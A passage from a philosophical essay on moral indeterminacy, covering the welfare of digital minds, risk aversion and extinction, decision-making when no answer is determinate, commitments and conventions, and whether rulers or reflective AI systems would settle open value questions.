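Counting subjective years assumes that felt time determines how much an experience weighs morally. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think subjective time is the right measure, and expect that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than humans. Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, asks how felt time bears on welfare, given that a minute can feel much longer or shorter than it is, and that small animals and digital people may experience time very differently from us. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research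 Agenda* lists the choice between felt and objective duration as an open question. If only clock time matters, the fast mind has one year of distinct experience instead of 100, the same amount as the copies.

"Subjective time" could mean at least two things. A minute of a dull lecture can feel endless without containing more thought than any other minute, whereas a mind running at 100 times normal speed has 100 times as many thoughts in a minute. We could measure how much a digital mind thinks and perhaps how long its minutes feel to it, but we couldn't learn from these measurements which of the two makes a pleasure worth more.

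Shulman and Bostrom call a being a *super-beneficiary* if it gets far more wellbeing than a human from the same resources, and a *super-patient* if it has higher moral status than a human. They expect super-beneficiaries partly for empirical reasons. The energy that sustains a human for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year. Digital minds might also feel pleasures as intense as our worst pains. Evolution may have given us stronger pains than pleasures because an animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, but can't gain nearly as much from any single meal.

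Other reasons depend on what welfare is. If welfare is getting what you want, we could create minds whose only desire is that there be at least fourteen stars, and they would be satisfied. Some philosophers think such a desire is too trivial to count, and no experiment on the minds could show whether these philosophers are right.

It is also hard to compare how strongly different minds want things. Economists represent a person's preferences with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Doubling every number in a digital mind's utility function would not change its choices, but its preferences would count for twice as much when we add them to a human's. So we cannot work out the correct scale from its behaviour. We could adjust every mind's scale so that each has equal influence, but then a digital thermostat might count as much as a person. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that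 we might look at the psychological features we use to judge how strongly people want things, such as the emotion that accompanies a desire. This may work for copies of human brains, but it is less clear what to look for in a mind that shares few of our emotions.

The size of a mind matters too. Suppose a mind ten times as large takes ten times the resources to run. If it has only five times the welfare, the same resources produce more welfare in many small minds. If it has twenty times the welfare, they produce more in a few giant ones. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds turned out to be the most efficient.

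They also propose a compromise that avoids some of these comparisons. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent, a total utilitarian would consider the result about 99.99 per cent as good as possible. It could still be very good for humans, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. But this only divides resources between humans and digital minds. Someone would still have to divide the larger share among copies, fast minds, tiny minds and giants, which requires knowing how to count and weigh them.

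### What a finished theory of consciousness would leave open

One could reply that most of this apparent indeterminacy is just ignorance. Kent compares it to paternity before anyone knew about DNA. If a woman had had several recent partners, people might reasonably have concluded that there was no fact about who her child's father was beyond who acted as the father. Genetics showed that there was a further fact. With a finished theory of consciousness, we might similarly learn which computers feel pain, where one stream of experience ends and another begins, and how intense each experience is.

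This is a good reply to anyone who thinks our present confusion means there are no answers. Much of philosophers' disagreement about whether flies and future AI systems are conscious probably reflects this kind of confusion. A theory might also show that the 20,000 conversations share a single stream of experience, or contain no experience.

How much else the theory would settle depends on its content. If it showed that consciousness is something over and above physical organisation, the silicon doppelganger would either have it or not. If materialism is true, Papineau's problem would remain, because scientists would have built the theory from the reports of humans, who have both P and S. There could also still be borderline cases. Even if we could use the theory to work out exactly how widely an AI system shares information internally, it might be indeterminate whether that is widely enough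 for consciousness.

Even a theory of consciousness with no such gaps would leave questions about value open. A DNA test can identify a child's biological father, but not whether she owes more to him than to the man who raised her. Likewise, a theory of consciousness could establish that 1,000 copies of a digital mind have 1,000 separate experiences, and we would still have to decide whether the last copy adds as much value as the first. Such questions about value are better candidates for moral indeterminacy than the question of which systems are conscious, though someone who thinks value simply adds up will say that they have answers too.

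A theory of consciousness also could not settle whether consciousness is what matters morally. *Consciousness ain't all that* (Levy, 2024) argues that we should take seriously the view that a being's functional properties make it morally important, and that consciousness may add relatively little. *Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen, 2025) argues that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing can be good or bad for it. If either view is right, proving that an AI system feels nothing would not show that we may treat it however we like.

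## Attitudes to risk as a test case

Suppose Ann persuades Omar to accept the total view, and they also agree about how many minds a data centre contains and how much each one counts. They now assign the same value to every possible future. They could still disagree about what to do, because our choices change only the chances of different futures, and Omar may care more than Ann about avoiding the bad ones.

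### Expected utility

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, does not allow for this disagreement. On this theory, we should multiply the utility of each possible outcome (a number that represents how good it is) by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species, however many she has already seen. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has an expected utility of 50, so according to expected utility theory she should go there. Yet it seems perfectly reasonable to prefer the certain 49.

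Expected utility theorists can account for caution only by changing the utilities. If the hundredth bird pleased Sheila less than the first, 100 birds might be worth less than twice as much as 49, and the safe reserve would have the higher expected utility. But in the example, every bird pleases her equally. On this theory, the utilities and probabilities determine the ranking, so a separate attitude to risk cannot change it.

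### Buchak's alternative

Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality*, defends a more permissive theory, on which rational people may also care about features of a gamble as a whole, such as how bad its worst outcome is. For a gamble with two outcomes, the risk-weighted expected utility is:

worse value + *r*(*p*) × (better value − worse value)

Here *p* is the chance of the better outcome and *r* is the person's risk function, which turns probabilities into weights. This function rises from 0 when *p* is 0 to 1 when *p* is 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an even chance of the better outcome has a weight of only a quarter.

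Ann and Omar are each choosing between a certain future and a gamble. On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best future we could realistically hope for is worth 1, the certain future is worth 0.5. The gamble gives a 60 per cent chance of the best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction. Ann maximises expected utility, so she values the gamble at 0.6 and takes it. Omar's risk function is *p*², so he values the gamble at 0.36 and keeps the certain future. Anyone whose risk function is *r*(*p*) = *p*ᵏ will prefer the certain future when *k* is above about 1.36.

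For a gamble with more than two outcomes, we start with the value of the worst outcome and add each successive improvement, weighted by the risk function *r* applied to the chance of doing at least that well. As *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains, we can write expected utility in the same form with plain probabilities as the weights, so Buchak adds only the risk function.

### Measuring how good a future is

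The disagreement between Ann and Omar makes sense only if we can say that the certain future is worth 0.5 without asking how anyone feels about gambles. We can sometimes do this, as on the total view, where a future with half as many equally happy lives is half as good.

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill instead define a future as worth 0.5 if it is as good as an even gamble between a best feasible future and extinction. By this definition, the 60 per cent gamble must be better than a future worth 0.5, so Omar cannot consistently call it worse. They add that we might hope for such a gamble and still think it wrong to take, for example because it imposes a large risk on other people.

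If we measured Omar's values in this way, we would mistake a difference in caution for a difference in values. He regards the certain future as equal to a gamble with about a 71 per cent chance of the best future, since 0.71² is about 0.5. We would record the certain future's value for him as 0.71, although he agrees with Ann that it contains half as much of everything that matters.

We would also misjudge his other choices if we relied on that number. He regards an even gamble between the certain future and the best one as equal to a 79 per cent chance of the best future and a 21 per cent chance of extinction. An expected utility calculation using 0.71 would put the equivalent chance of the best future at 85 per cent. Forethought avoids this mismatch by considering only moral views that satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, but accepts that a view might violate them without being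 obviously unreasonable.

A defender of the definition could reply that there was no independent fact for Omar to agree with. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) note that some philosophers, including Broome, think the question "how much better?" is at best ambiguous and use expected value to give it a definite meaning. This view is plausible when one future has more freedom and another has more art, because these goods have no obvious common unit. It is harder to believe when one future has exactly twice as many equally happy people as another.

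### Can more than one attitude be rational?

Buchak argues for permissiveness on the grounds that decision theory is about taking the means to our ends, and our ends may not settle how to trade a chance of doing very well against a guarantee of doing fairly well. Many people's choices in a lottery devised by the economist Maurice Allais seem to fit her theory better than the standard one. The lottery has 100 tickets, and people choose first between A and B and then between C and D.

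| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer B to A but C to D. No assignment of utilities to the prizes makes both choices maximise expected utility, but both can be right with Omar's risk function. If $1 million is worth 1 to him and $5 million is worth 2, B beats A by 1 to 0.99, and C beats D by 0.02 to 0.012.

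The usual objection is that this pattern violates the independence axiom, on which a result that two options share should make no difference to which is better. Tickets 1 to 89 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. If we ignore those tickets, A is identical to C and B to D. Ahmed points out in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that the standard theory therefore requires anyone who prefers B to A to prefer D to C as well. If you have drawn ticket 95, what you would have won with ticket 40 seems irrelevant. But you choose before the draw, when you have to evaluate the gamble as a whole, and only B guarantees a prize, so someone who cares about guarantees will not agree that the shared tickets are irrelevant.

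The objection from sequential choice is harder to answer. Suppose Omar has chosen B, then learns that his ticket is one of the last eleven and gets a chance to switch to A. B now gives him $1 million for certain, and A gives him a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. He values the gamble at about 1.65 and the certain million at 1, so he would switch. Yet before the draw he preferred B and would have paid a little to prevent himself from switching. Ann never has this problem. Omar could resolve to stick to his plan, but he would then have to act against his preference when offered the switch.

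If these objections show that Omar is reasoning badly, idealised reflection would correct him and he would come to agree with Ann. They do show that his attitude has disadvantages, but it isn't clear that accepting them is an error, since he may just care enough about guarantees to do so. If it is not an error, Ann and Omar could reflect perfectly and still disagree about the 60 per cent gamble.

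### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

Longtermists think our most urgent priority is to ensure that humanity has a long and good future. They often argue that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction has enormous expected value. Pettigrew asks what happens to this argument if we are averse to risk. His model has four possible futures, each valued in years of extremely happy human life.

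| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99 per cent |
| Early extinction | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Suppose a donation lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 and raises the other three probabilities in proportion. The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, so the donation adds about a billion happy years in expectation.

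If *r*(*p*) = *p*¹·⁵ instead, the weight on the happy future falls to about 3 in 100 million, while the weight on the miserable future rises to about 15 in 100 million. The miserable future counts for almost five times as much as the happy one, although it is far less likely. By this standard, the donation makes things worse, and raising the probability of a painless extinction would make them better. This degree of caution is not extreme, since in Sheila's position it would make an even chance of seeing 100 birds worth about as much as seeing 35 for certain.

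Pettigrew presents the argument as a challenge to longtermists and does not conclude that anyone should hasten extinction. He is agnostic about how to answer the challenge. One could, for example, reject the total view or deny that a moral choice should reflect aversion to risk.

The result holds for different initial probabilities of extinction, but it depends on other assumptions. If art and science made the happy future more than about 2.5 times as good without making the miserable one worse, the donation would be worthwhile again. With an exponent of 1.6, the happy future would have to be about eight times as good. In the original model, the verdict changes at an exponent of about 1.4. Two people with exponents of 1.3 and 1.5 would therefore disagree about whether preventing extinction is good, even if they agreed about every number in the table.

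Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) reply in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* that even someone desperate to avoid the miserable future should not try to hasten extinction. We could instead work directly against threats such as permanent totalitarianism and factory farming. Whatever our attitude to risk, if we reduce the probability of the miserable future by a given amount, it is better to shift that probability to a middling or happy future than to extinction. Realistic attempts to cause extinction would also probably involve violence, and could make a miserable future more likely. This is a convincing reply to the practical conclusion, but Ann and Omar could still disagree about how to divide their money between preventing extinction and improving the futures in which humanity survives.

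Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also find an odd result in the decision theory itself. In their example, civilisations on two planets, ours and another, have a 70 per cent chance of both becoming utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30 per cent chance of both becoming dystopias, worth −100 each. An extinct planet is worth 0. With Omar's risk function, a single planet's gamble is worth −2, so he would prefer that neither civilisation continued. If ours ended now, the other planet's gamble would still go ahead. If we waited, we would have an even chance of finding a way to stop civilisation from emerging there, and would end ours later either way.

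Waiting scores −15.5, much worse than −2, even though Omar should apparently welcome the chance to prevent a gamble that he thinks is not worth taking. Adding a middle outcome, in which both planets are extinct, cuts the weight on utopia from 49 to about 12 per cent, while the weight on dystopia falls only from 51 to about 28 per cent. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this result is a good enough reason to abandon the theory. The result does make risk aversion look less like a simple concern to avoid terrible outcomes.

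### Tiny chances of vast value

Beckstead and Thomas show that even a cautious person can find it hard to refuse long shots. In their example, you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999, then 100 years with a probability 0.1 per cent lower again, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers your chances, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 swaps, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

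A theory of how to value such tickets must therefore have at least one of three unattractive features. It may be *reckless*, and rank an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough prize above any certain benefit. It may be *timid*, and sometimes allow us to reject an arbitrarily large increase in the prize to avoid a tiny reduction in its probability. Or it may imply that "better than" is not transitive.

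Omar's risk function gives a one-in-a-million chance a weight of one in a trillion, but he would still choose that chance over a certain benefit if the prize were more than a trillion times as good. To be timid, he would need to put an upper limit on how good outcomes can be, or almost ignore the most extreme possibilities. An upper limit has strange effects. If distant galaxies held so many happy people that the universe was already close to the limit, ending poverty on Earth would have almost no value.

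*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that we should accept what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Harris's *Summary* illustrates the choice with a donor who can spend £1,500 either on mosquito nets that will almost certainly save a life, or on a project to simulate brains that is probably physically impossible but could allow valuable life to continue indefinitely. Preferring the brain project sounds fanatical, but Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must turn down intuitively attractive trade-offs and let the ranking of present options depend on remote events they cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt.

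Like Arrhenius's theorem about populations, the trilemma shows that we must give up something plausible, but not that several ways of doing so are equally good. Someone impressed by Wilkinson's arguments will think the fanatical answer is surprising but correct. For anyone who prefers an upper limit, its height is another free parameter. Two people could agree about every ordinary gamble and still set limits that differ by a factor of a thousand.

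### Whose attitude should govern a choice for everyone?

A gamble with humanity's future affects people with many different attitudes to risk, and it seems wrong for Ann to impose her own on them. Under Buchak's Risk Principle, when we choose for another person, we should use that person's risk attitude if we know it, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable attitude. As a rough limit, she suggests that it is not unreasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half. With an exponent of about 2.6, which fits this limit, the 60 per cent gamble is worth only 0.27.

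Pettigrew thinks this principle gives too much power to the most cautious people. He would combine everyone's attitudes and give the more cautious ones extra weight. His example is a climber who must decide whether to lead seven others, all roped to her, up a dangerous slope. Five of the eight would accept the risk and three would not, and he thinks she should turn back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest a simpler explanation, that she should not expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This would also explain why we may give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash without asking how they feel about risk.

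It is also unclear how to respect a group's attitudes to risk. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, imagines two people who each have a welfare level of 5. We can flip a coin that will put one of them at 11 and the other at 0. Total welfare is certain to rise from 10 to 11, so if we apply a risk function to the total, we should flip the coin. But if both people have Omar's risk function, each values the flip at 2.75 and would much rather stay at 5.

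Mogensen thinks that respecting people's attitudes to risk means looking at each person's own prospects, which would rule out the coin flip. That method fails when we choose for the far future. Someone who will exist only if humanity survives has no welfare level if it goes extinct, so we cannot calculate what the gamble is worth to them. Most of the people affected by the 60 per cent gamble are in this position.

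Future people's attitudes may also depend on what we choose. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine that if you have a child now, the child will have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and will grow up cautious. If you wait, you will have a different child, who is certain to have a merely satisfactory life and will grow up to love risk. The cautious child's attitude favours waiting and the risk-loving child's favours having a child now, so whichever child you have, that child's attitude implies that you should have made the other choice.

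### A gap or a permission?

If nobody else's attitude settles the matter, Ann and Omar may each be entitled to use their own. The question can still have an answer, namely that both taking the gamble and refusing it are permissible, like the view in Dworkin's example that abortion is permissible but not mandatory. If that answer is correct, it is determinate that neither Ann by gambling nor Omar by refusing does anything wrong.

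Suppose instead that morality requires a particular degree of caution but it is indeterminate which, so that every exponent from 1 to 2.6 is a permissible sharpening. Taking the 60 per cent gamble would then be required on sharpenings below about 1.36 and forbidden on those above. It would be indeterminate whether Ann acts wrongly when she takes it, so we could not reassure her that taking it is permissible.

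Buchak's argument fits better with a permission to choose among attitudes to risk than with indeterminacy, because she holds that several attitudes are fully rational, not that there is one correct attitude with vague boundaries. But an attitude can be rationally permissible without being morally permissible. Mogensen points out that indifference to the suffering of innocent people may be rational, although it is clearly unethical. Someone could accept everything Buchak says about rationality and still think that morality demands a particular degree of caution when the survival of humanity is at stake.

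We can also ask which option is better, not just which we may choose. In the published version of *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) argues that if no risk function is privileged in the pursuit of good outcomes, people who think that only outcomes matter must conclude that none is privileged at all. There may then be no fact about whether the 60 per cent gamble is better than the certain future, even though it is a fact that we may choose either.

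Sheila needs only a permission to pick a nature reserve, but Ann and Omar share one future, and they cannot gamble with it and also keep it safe. Even if each has a determinate permission to act on his or her own attitude to risk, they still face a residual choice about what to do together.

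## How to choose when no answer is determinate

Someone choosing alone can also face a residual choice. Suppose Maya has the bag of goods from Williams's example and must give it to one of two charities. To use invented numbers, it would pay for 10 nights of shelter at the homeless charity or 30 music lessons at the arts charity. Valuing a night of shelter at anywhere from 1 to 6 lessons is a permissible sharpening. The homeless charity is better if a night is worth more than 3 lessons, and the arts charity is better if it is worth less, so neither gift is determinately better. Maya must still choose, even though she knows all this.

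### Rules for a single choice

The most permissive rule lets Maya do anything that is not determinately wrong. Neither gift is determinately wrong, so she may make either. A stricter rule would allow only what is determinately permissible, which would exclude both gifts. Williams objects that no one in Maya's position can follow the advice to "do neither".

The permissive rule can seem too lax. In one of Williams's examples, you have promised to bring a bowerbird something blue, and you have a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. The spoon would determinately keep your promise, so surely you should bring it. But the rule also allows you to bring the fork, because it is indeterminate whether the fork would keep your promise, and so bringing it is not determinately wrong.

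Williams keeps the permissive rule and adds an account of how a conscientious person would apply it. On this account, Maya has to decide on the exchange rate as well as the charity. If she chooses the homeless charity, she judges that a night of shelter is worth more than 3 lessons, and she resolves to act on that judgement in similar cases later. Her judgement has no grounds, but anyone who blamed her for it would have to hold that the arts charity was better, which is equally groundless.

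Williams admits that this is uncomfortable. Once Maya has made up her mind, she thinks the other gift would have been wrong, but she knows she could just as easily have chosen it. Her method is unreliable by her own standards, even if it gave the right result this time. A conscientious person avoids such methods when she can, so she brings the bird the spoon. If her only options were the fork and a red knife, she would bring the fork. This explains what is wrong with a person who brings the fork when a spoon is available, though many of us would also say that the act itself is wrong.

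Maya could instead weigh the sharpenings as if they were uncertain possibilities. If she gives equal weight to every rate from 1 to 6, the average is 3.5, so 10 nights are worth 35 lessons and the homeless charity wins. This method assumes that indeterminacy calls for the same attitude as ordinary uncertainty, so that Maya can divide her confidence among the rates. Epistemicists can accept this, since they think there is a correct rate. Williams thinks Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron's view of the future supports the method better. On their view, it may be unsettled whether floods will stop tomorrow's trains, although we are right to be uncertain about it in the ordinary way. But nothing will ever settle the rate between shelter and music in the way that tomorrow will settle whether the trains run.

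Even if Maya accepts the assumption, the average depends on the scale she uses, as it did with critical levels. If she instead gives equal weight to every value of a lesson from one-sixth of a night to a whole night, the average is seven-twelfths of a night, so 30 lessons are worth 17.5 nights and the arts charity wins.

This is also a problem for theories on which truth comes in degrees. Williams thinks these theories handle the spoon and the fork better than other revisions of classical logic, because they tell us to choose the option whose permissibility is most true. But if we measure a claim's degree of truth by the share of sharpenings on which it is true, "the homeless charity is better" is 60 per cent true on Maya's first scale and 20 per cent true on her second.

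### Opaque sweetening

Hard choices become harder when they involve chance. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) considers someone who has no preference between two prizes and would still have none if either became slightly better. In a version that Ryan Doody discusses in a chapter for Andersson and Herlitz, the prizes are a skiing holiday and a beach holiday. A fair coin decides which holiday goes in which box, and someone then adds one dollar to the first box. You must choose a box without looking inside.

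| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Box with the dollar | Skiing holiday and $1 | Beach holiday and $1 |
| Plain box | Beach holiday | Skiing holiday |

One argument is that you should take the box with the dollar, because both boxes give you an even chance of each holiday and only that one adds a dollar. The other argument is that you need not prefer either box. If the coin landed heads, you have no preference between skiing with a dollar and the beach, and if it landed tails, you have none between the beach with a dollar and skiing. You therefore know that you would not prefer the box with the dollar if you could see inside both, so it is unclear why you must prefer it now. Hare calls this a fork in the road for decision theory and shows how to extend the standard theory in either direction.

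Doody brings out the conflict by adding a third box, which has the same holidays as the first box but no dollar. The first box is better than the third however the coin landed. The third box and the plain box offer the same holidays with the same chances, so they seem equally good. If so, the first box is better than the plain one. Anyone who thinks you may take either the first box or the plain one has to reject a step in this argument, most likely the claim that boxes offering the same prizes with the same chances are equally good.

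*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) argues for taking the dollar. It denies that you can always defer to what your better-informed self would think. Suppose both boxes contain a skiing holiday and a coin toss decides which one also contains a dollar. You know you would not be indifferent if you could see inside, but you should be indifferent now. So a defender of the second argument has to explain why you may defer to a lack of preference but not to a lack of indifference.

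They also suggest comparing what counts in favour of each option. In the holiday case, the chances of snow and of sea are the same for both boxes, so only the money differs. The same approach explains why you might prefer a job paying $160,000 with 35 days' holiday to an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, even if you have no preference between the first job and either of the others on its own. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is worse in both respects.

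Sharpenings give another reason to take the dollar. If it is indeterminate which holiday is better, each sharpening assigns the holidays definite values. On every sharpening, the two boxes offer the same chances of the same values, except that one adds a dollar. So the box with the dollar is determinately the better gamble, both for Ann and for the more cautious Omar. If you ought to take the better gamble, even the permissive rule rules out the plain box.

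Doody offers a case that makes this harder to accept. Suppose the extra money is $20. You can pay $2.50 for the sweetened box or let the roll of a die decide. If the die lands on one, you get the plain box, and otherwise you get the sweetened box free. Paying leaves you with $17.50, compared with an average of about $16.67 from rolling the die, so an argument based on chances favours paying. But five times out of six you will have paid for something you would have got free, and the sixth time you will have paid to avoid a box whose contents you do not consider worse. Doody thinks that anyone who says you must pay needs to explain why. The best explanation is probably that your chances of each holiday are the same either way and paying leaves you with more money on average.

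Katie Steele's chapter in the same book describes a similar choice with no uncertainty. You can give Pablo an opera ticket and his twin Penelope a match ticket, or give Pablo the match ticket and Penelope the opera ticket, plus a dollar each. The twins benefit equally from the same things, but neither ticket is better than the other, even with a dollar added. So neither option is better for either twin, yet the one with the extra dollars is clearly better overall. Steele points out that a version of you who cared about only one twin would have no authority over your choice. A policy may therefore be determinately better than the alternative as a whole, even if its effect on each person is neither better nor worse.

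### Permitted choices that add up to a loss

The permissive rule can also allow Maya to reach a worse outcome when she chooses more than once. Suppose she starts with enough money for 11 nights of shelter, and someone offers to exchange it for 30 music lessons. The 11 nights are worth between 11 and 66 lessons, so accepting is not determinately wrong. Someone then offers her 10 nights for the 30 lessons, and accepting that is not determinately wrong either. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with 10 nights instead of 11, which is worse on every sharpening.

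The first exchange is an improvement only if a night is worth less than about 2.7 lessons, and the second only if a night is worth more than 3, so no single rate makes both exchanges improvements. This is why Williams thinks making up one's mind has to include a resolution about later choices. If Maya accepts the first offer because she judges that a night is worth less than 2.7 lessons, she will refuse the second.

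Williams's *Decision making under indeterminacy* also describes a solution that does not require Maya to judge what the rate is. She could stay undecided and keep a record of her choices to make sure they do not conflict. Before each exchange, she would check whether at least one permissible rate supports both that exchange and every choice on the record. After accepting the lessons, she could not exchange them for 10 nights, but she could exchange them for 12, since a rate of 2.6 supports both exchanges.

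The 11 nights should affect what Maya does now, even though she no longer has them. A stranger with the same 30 lessons and no history could accept the 10 nights, but if Maya ignores her history, she can lose another night with every pair of exchanges. She should avoid the pair as a whole, and she can do that only if she remembers the first exchange when she considers the second.

Institutions may find it harder than individuals to make consistent choices over time because different people make the decisions. One government might accept a lower standard of living for the sake of a larger population. Its successor might accept a smaller population for a partial return to the old standard. Each change could be permissible on its own, but together they could leave a country with as many people as before and a lower standard of living.

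### Chang on commitment

Neither keeping records nor making a groundless judgement gives Maya a reason to prefer one charity. Chang (2009), in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, argues that the world gives us some of our reasons and we create others by an act of will. Some people have most reason to work on Wall Street and others to teach, and Chang thinks these differences express who people are. On her view, if the two gifts are on a par, Maya could commit herself to the arts and so give herself most reason to choose the arts charity. This resembles Carlsmith's idea that some choices create the values they express.

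In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang argues that when you commit yourself to someone in a romantic relationship, your will is the source of some of your reasons to do things for them. In her example, Harry is $50 short of the price of a Broadway ticket. You would not normally have a reason to help a stranger pay for a ticket, but you may well have one if Harry is your child, friend or lover. Chang distinguishes these commitments from promises, which give you reasons because there is already a norm that people should keep them.

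One could object that this is still arbitrary picking. Before Maya commits, she has no more reason to commit to the arts than to the homeless. If she can withdraw her commitment whenever she likes, it hardly constrains her, and if she cannot, we need to know why a past act of will should bind her. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang grants that a power to create reasons by willing seems mysterious. In *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Schaab (2019) argues that Chang's account cannot by itself explain how a mere act of will could have such force. He proposes that when we commit ourselves, we hold ourselves accountable and so acquire an obligation to ourselves.

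Chang could reply that commitment and picking have different effects later on. If Maya tosses a coin this year, she has no reason to make the same choice next year, but if she commits herself to the arts, switching next year would mean giving up on something. The difference is real, but a resolution of the kind Williams describes would have much the same effect without creating new reasons. Williams argues in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* that the features Chang finds in choices between conflicting values also occur in indeterminate cases where no values conflict. If so, those features are not good evidence that we can create reasons.

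Chang's account is most attractive for careers and relationships, where people are largely deciding how to live their own lives. Maya's commitment to the arts might give her a reason to choose the arts charity, but it would not give that reason to the person who sleeps outside because of her choice.

### Promises, waivers and conventions

In *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, Dougherty (2016) explains why arbitrary choices trouble us more when they affect other people. We want to be able to justify our choices to anyone they disadvantage, but if we chose arbitrarily, we have no reason to give them. He suggests that we would rather toss a coin because everyone can see that the result is unbiased, whereas even the person choosing may wonder whether she has favoured herself.

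In Dougherty's main example, a neighbourhood has no rules about noisy parties. Noise at 8 p.m. is determinately permissible and noise at 3 a.m. is determinately wrong, but a party that is noisy until 11.30 p.m. is a borderline case. If you hold such a party, your neighbours are neither clearly entitled to resent you nor clearly obliged to forgive you.

The neighbours can settle the matter themselves. If they all promise to end their parties by ten, it becomes determinately wrong for any of them to go on later. They can also make morality more permissive by waiving their claims. If they all agree to allow noise until midnight, nobody has a claim against a party that ends at 11.30. The agreement changes what the neighbours owe one another, rather than revealing an answer that was there all along.

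Dougherty thinks a convention can do the same without an explicit agreement. Suppose Jones arbitrarily ends her party at midnight, Smith copies her the next week, and others follow. If the neighbours only grudgingly put up with this, the moral facts don't change. But if everyone accepts midnight as the local rule and knows that everyone else does too, they have in effect waived their claims against noise before midnight and become obliged to stop by then.

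This does not work if a minority openly objects, because the majority cannot waive the minority's claims. But the minority may accept that a majority vote should settle such matters, or may stay silent when it could easily object, which others can reasonably take as agreement. Unjust conventions may not work either. If members of an oppressed group have come to believe that they ought to defer to a privileged group, their acceptance typically does not waive their claims.

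The most important limit is that people can waive only their own claims. Dougherty considers a doctor whose patient has strong reasons for an abortion when it is indeterminate whether the fetus is a person. Even if everyone in the community agreed to permit the abortion, it would not become determinately permissible, because any claim against it would belong to the fetus. The community could promise not to punish the doctor. It could also take on an obligation not to perform such abortions, which would make them determinately wrong, but this would deprive women of a valuable freedom.

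People who do not yet exist cannot waive claims either. Suppose everyone alive agreed that creating people at wellbeing level 10 is acceptable. The living could waive their own claims against the burdens of a larger population, but not any claims the new people might have about the lives they would get. The agreement also would not settle whether Ann's large world is better than Bill's small one, which may not depend on anyone's claims.

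Members of the present generation could still promise one another not to create anyone below level 20. It would then be determinately wrong for them to break the promise, at least if the promise was not unjust. But the promise would not bind later generations, and it would not be a neutral precaution, because it would rule out the world Ann prefers but not the one Bill prefers.

Dougherty's limit also applies to a digital mind whose moral status is indeterminate. A company and its customers could agree that it is fine to delete the system, but any claim against deletion would belong to the system. Asking for the system's consent might not help, because it may have no claim to waive if it is not a person, and its makers may have trained it to agree if it is. Its consent would then be suspect for the same reason as the deference of an oppressed group. If the company promised its customers never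 to delete the system, it would have a determinate obligation to them, but whether it owed the system anything would remain open.

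## How starting values and bargaining would settle open questions

Nobody needs a promise or a convention if one person can decide alone. Suppose Ann controls everything needed to create either world. She reflects perfectly, still prefers the large world and creates it. If Bill had been in control, he would have created the small one. If neither ranking is determinately correct, neither would be making a mistake, and which world exists depends only on who was in control.

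### One ruler's values

Starting values only partly explain what a ruler would do. Maya would create the large world or the small one depending on which of her two books she read first. To predict a ruler's choice, we would also need to know how she revises her values, including whom she listens to and what she refuses to reconsider.

In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill reports that a surprising number of people think a single world ruler would have quite a good chance of bringing about a near-best future. Their optimism would be reasonable if reflection led everyone to the same values, but that reason for optimism doesn't apply to the questions that reflection leaves open.

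A ruler may also not want to reflect very far. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in Forethought's essay on convergence that politicians choose advisers who broadly share their worldview, and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is wrong. People can expect that reflection would change their minds, yet not care. Someone buying her partner a birthday present might suspect that, after countless years of thought, she would see no reason to put her partner's interests above a stranger's, but she would probably still buy the present.

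*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes giving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. This is an attractive alternative to locking in present values if reflection would correct mistakes in those values. On an open question, there is no such mistake to correct, and the AI's conclusion might depend on its training, as Maya's depends on her reading. Its designers would then have settled the question, perhaps without noticing.

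People could run an AI's reflection many times from different starting points. If 70 per cent of the runs favoured a large world and 30 per cent a small one, someone would still have to decide whether to follow the majority, look for a compromise or pick a run at random. Groups of people with different values face the same choice.

### Moral trade

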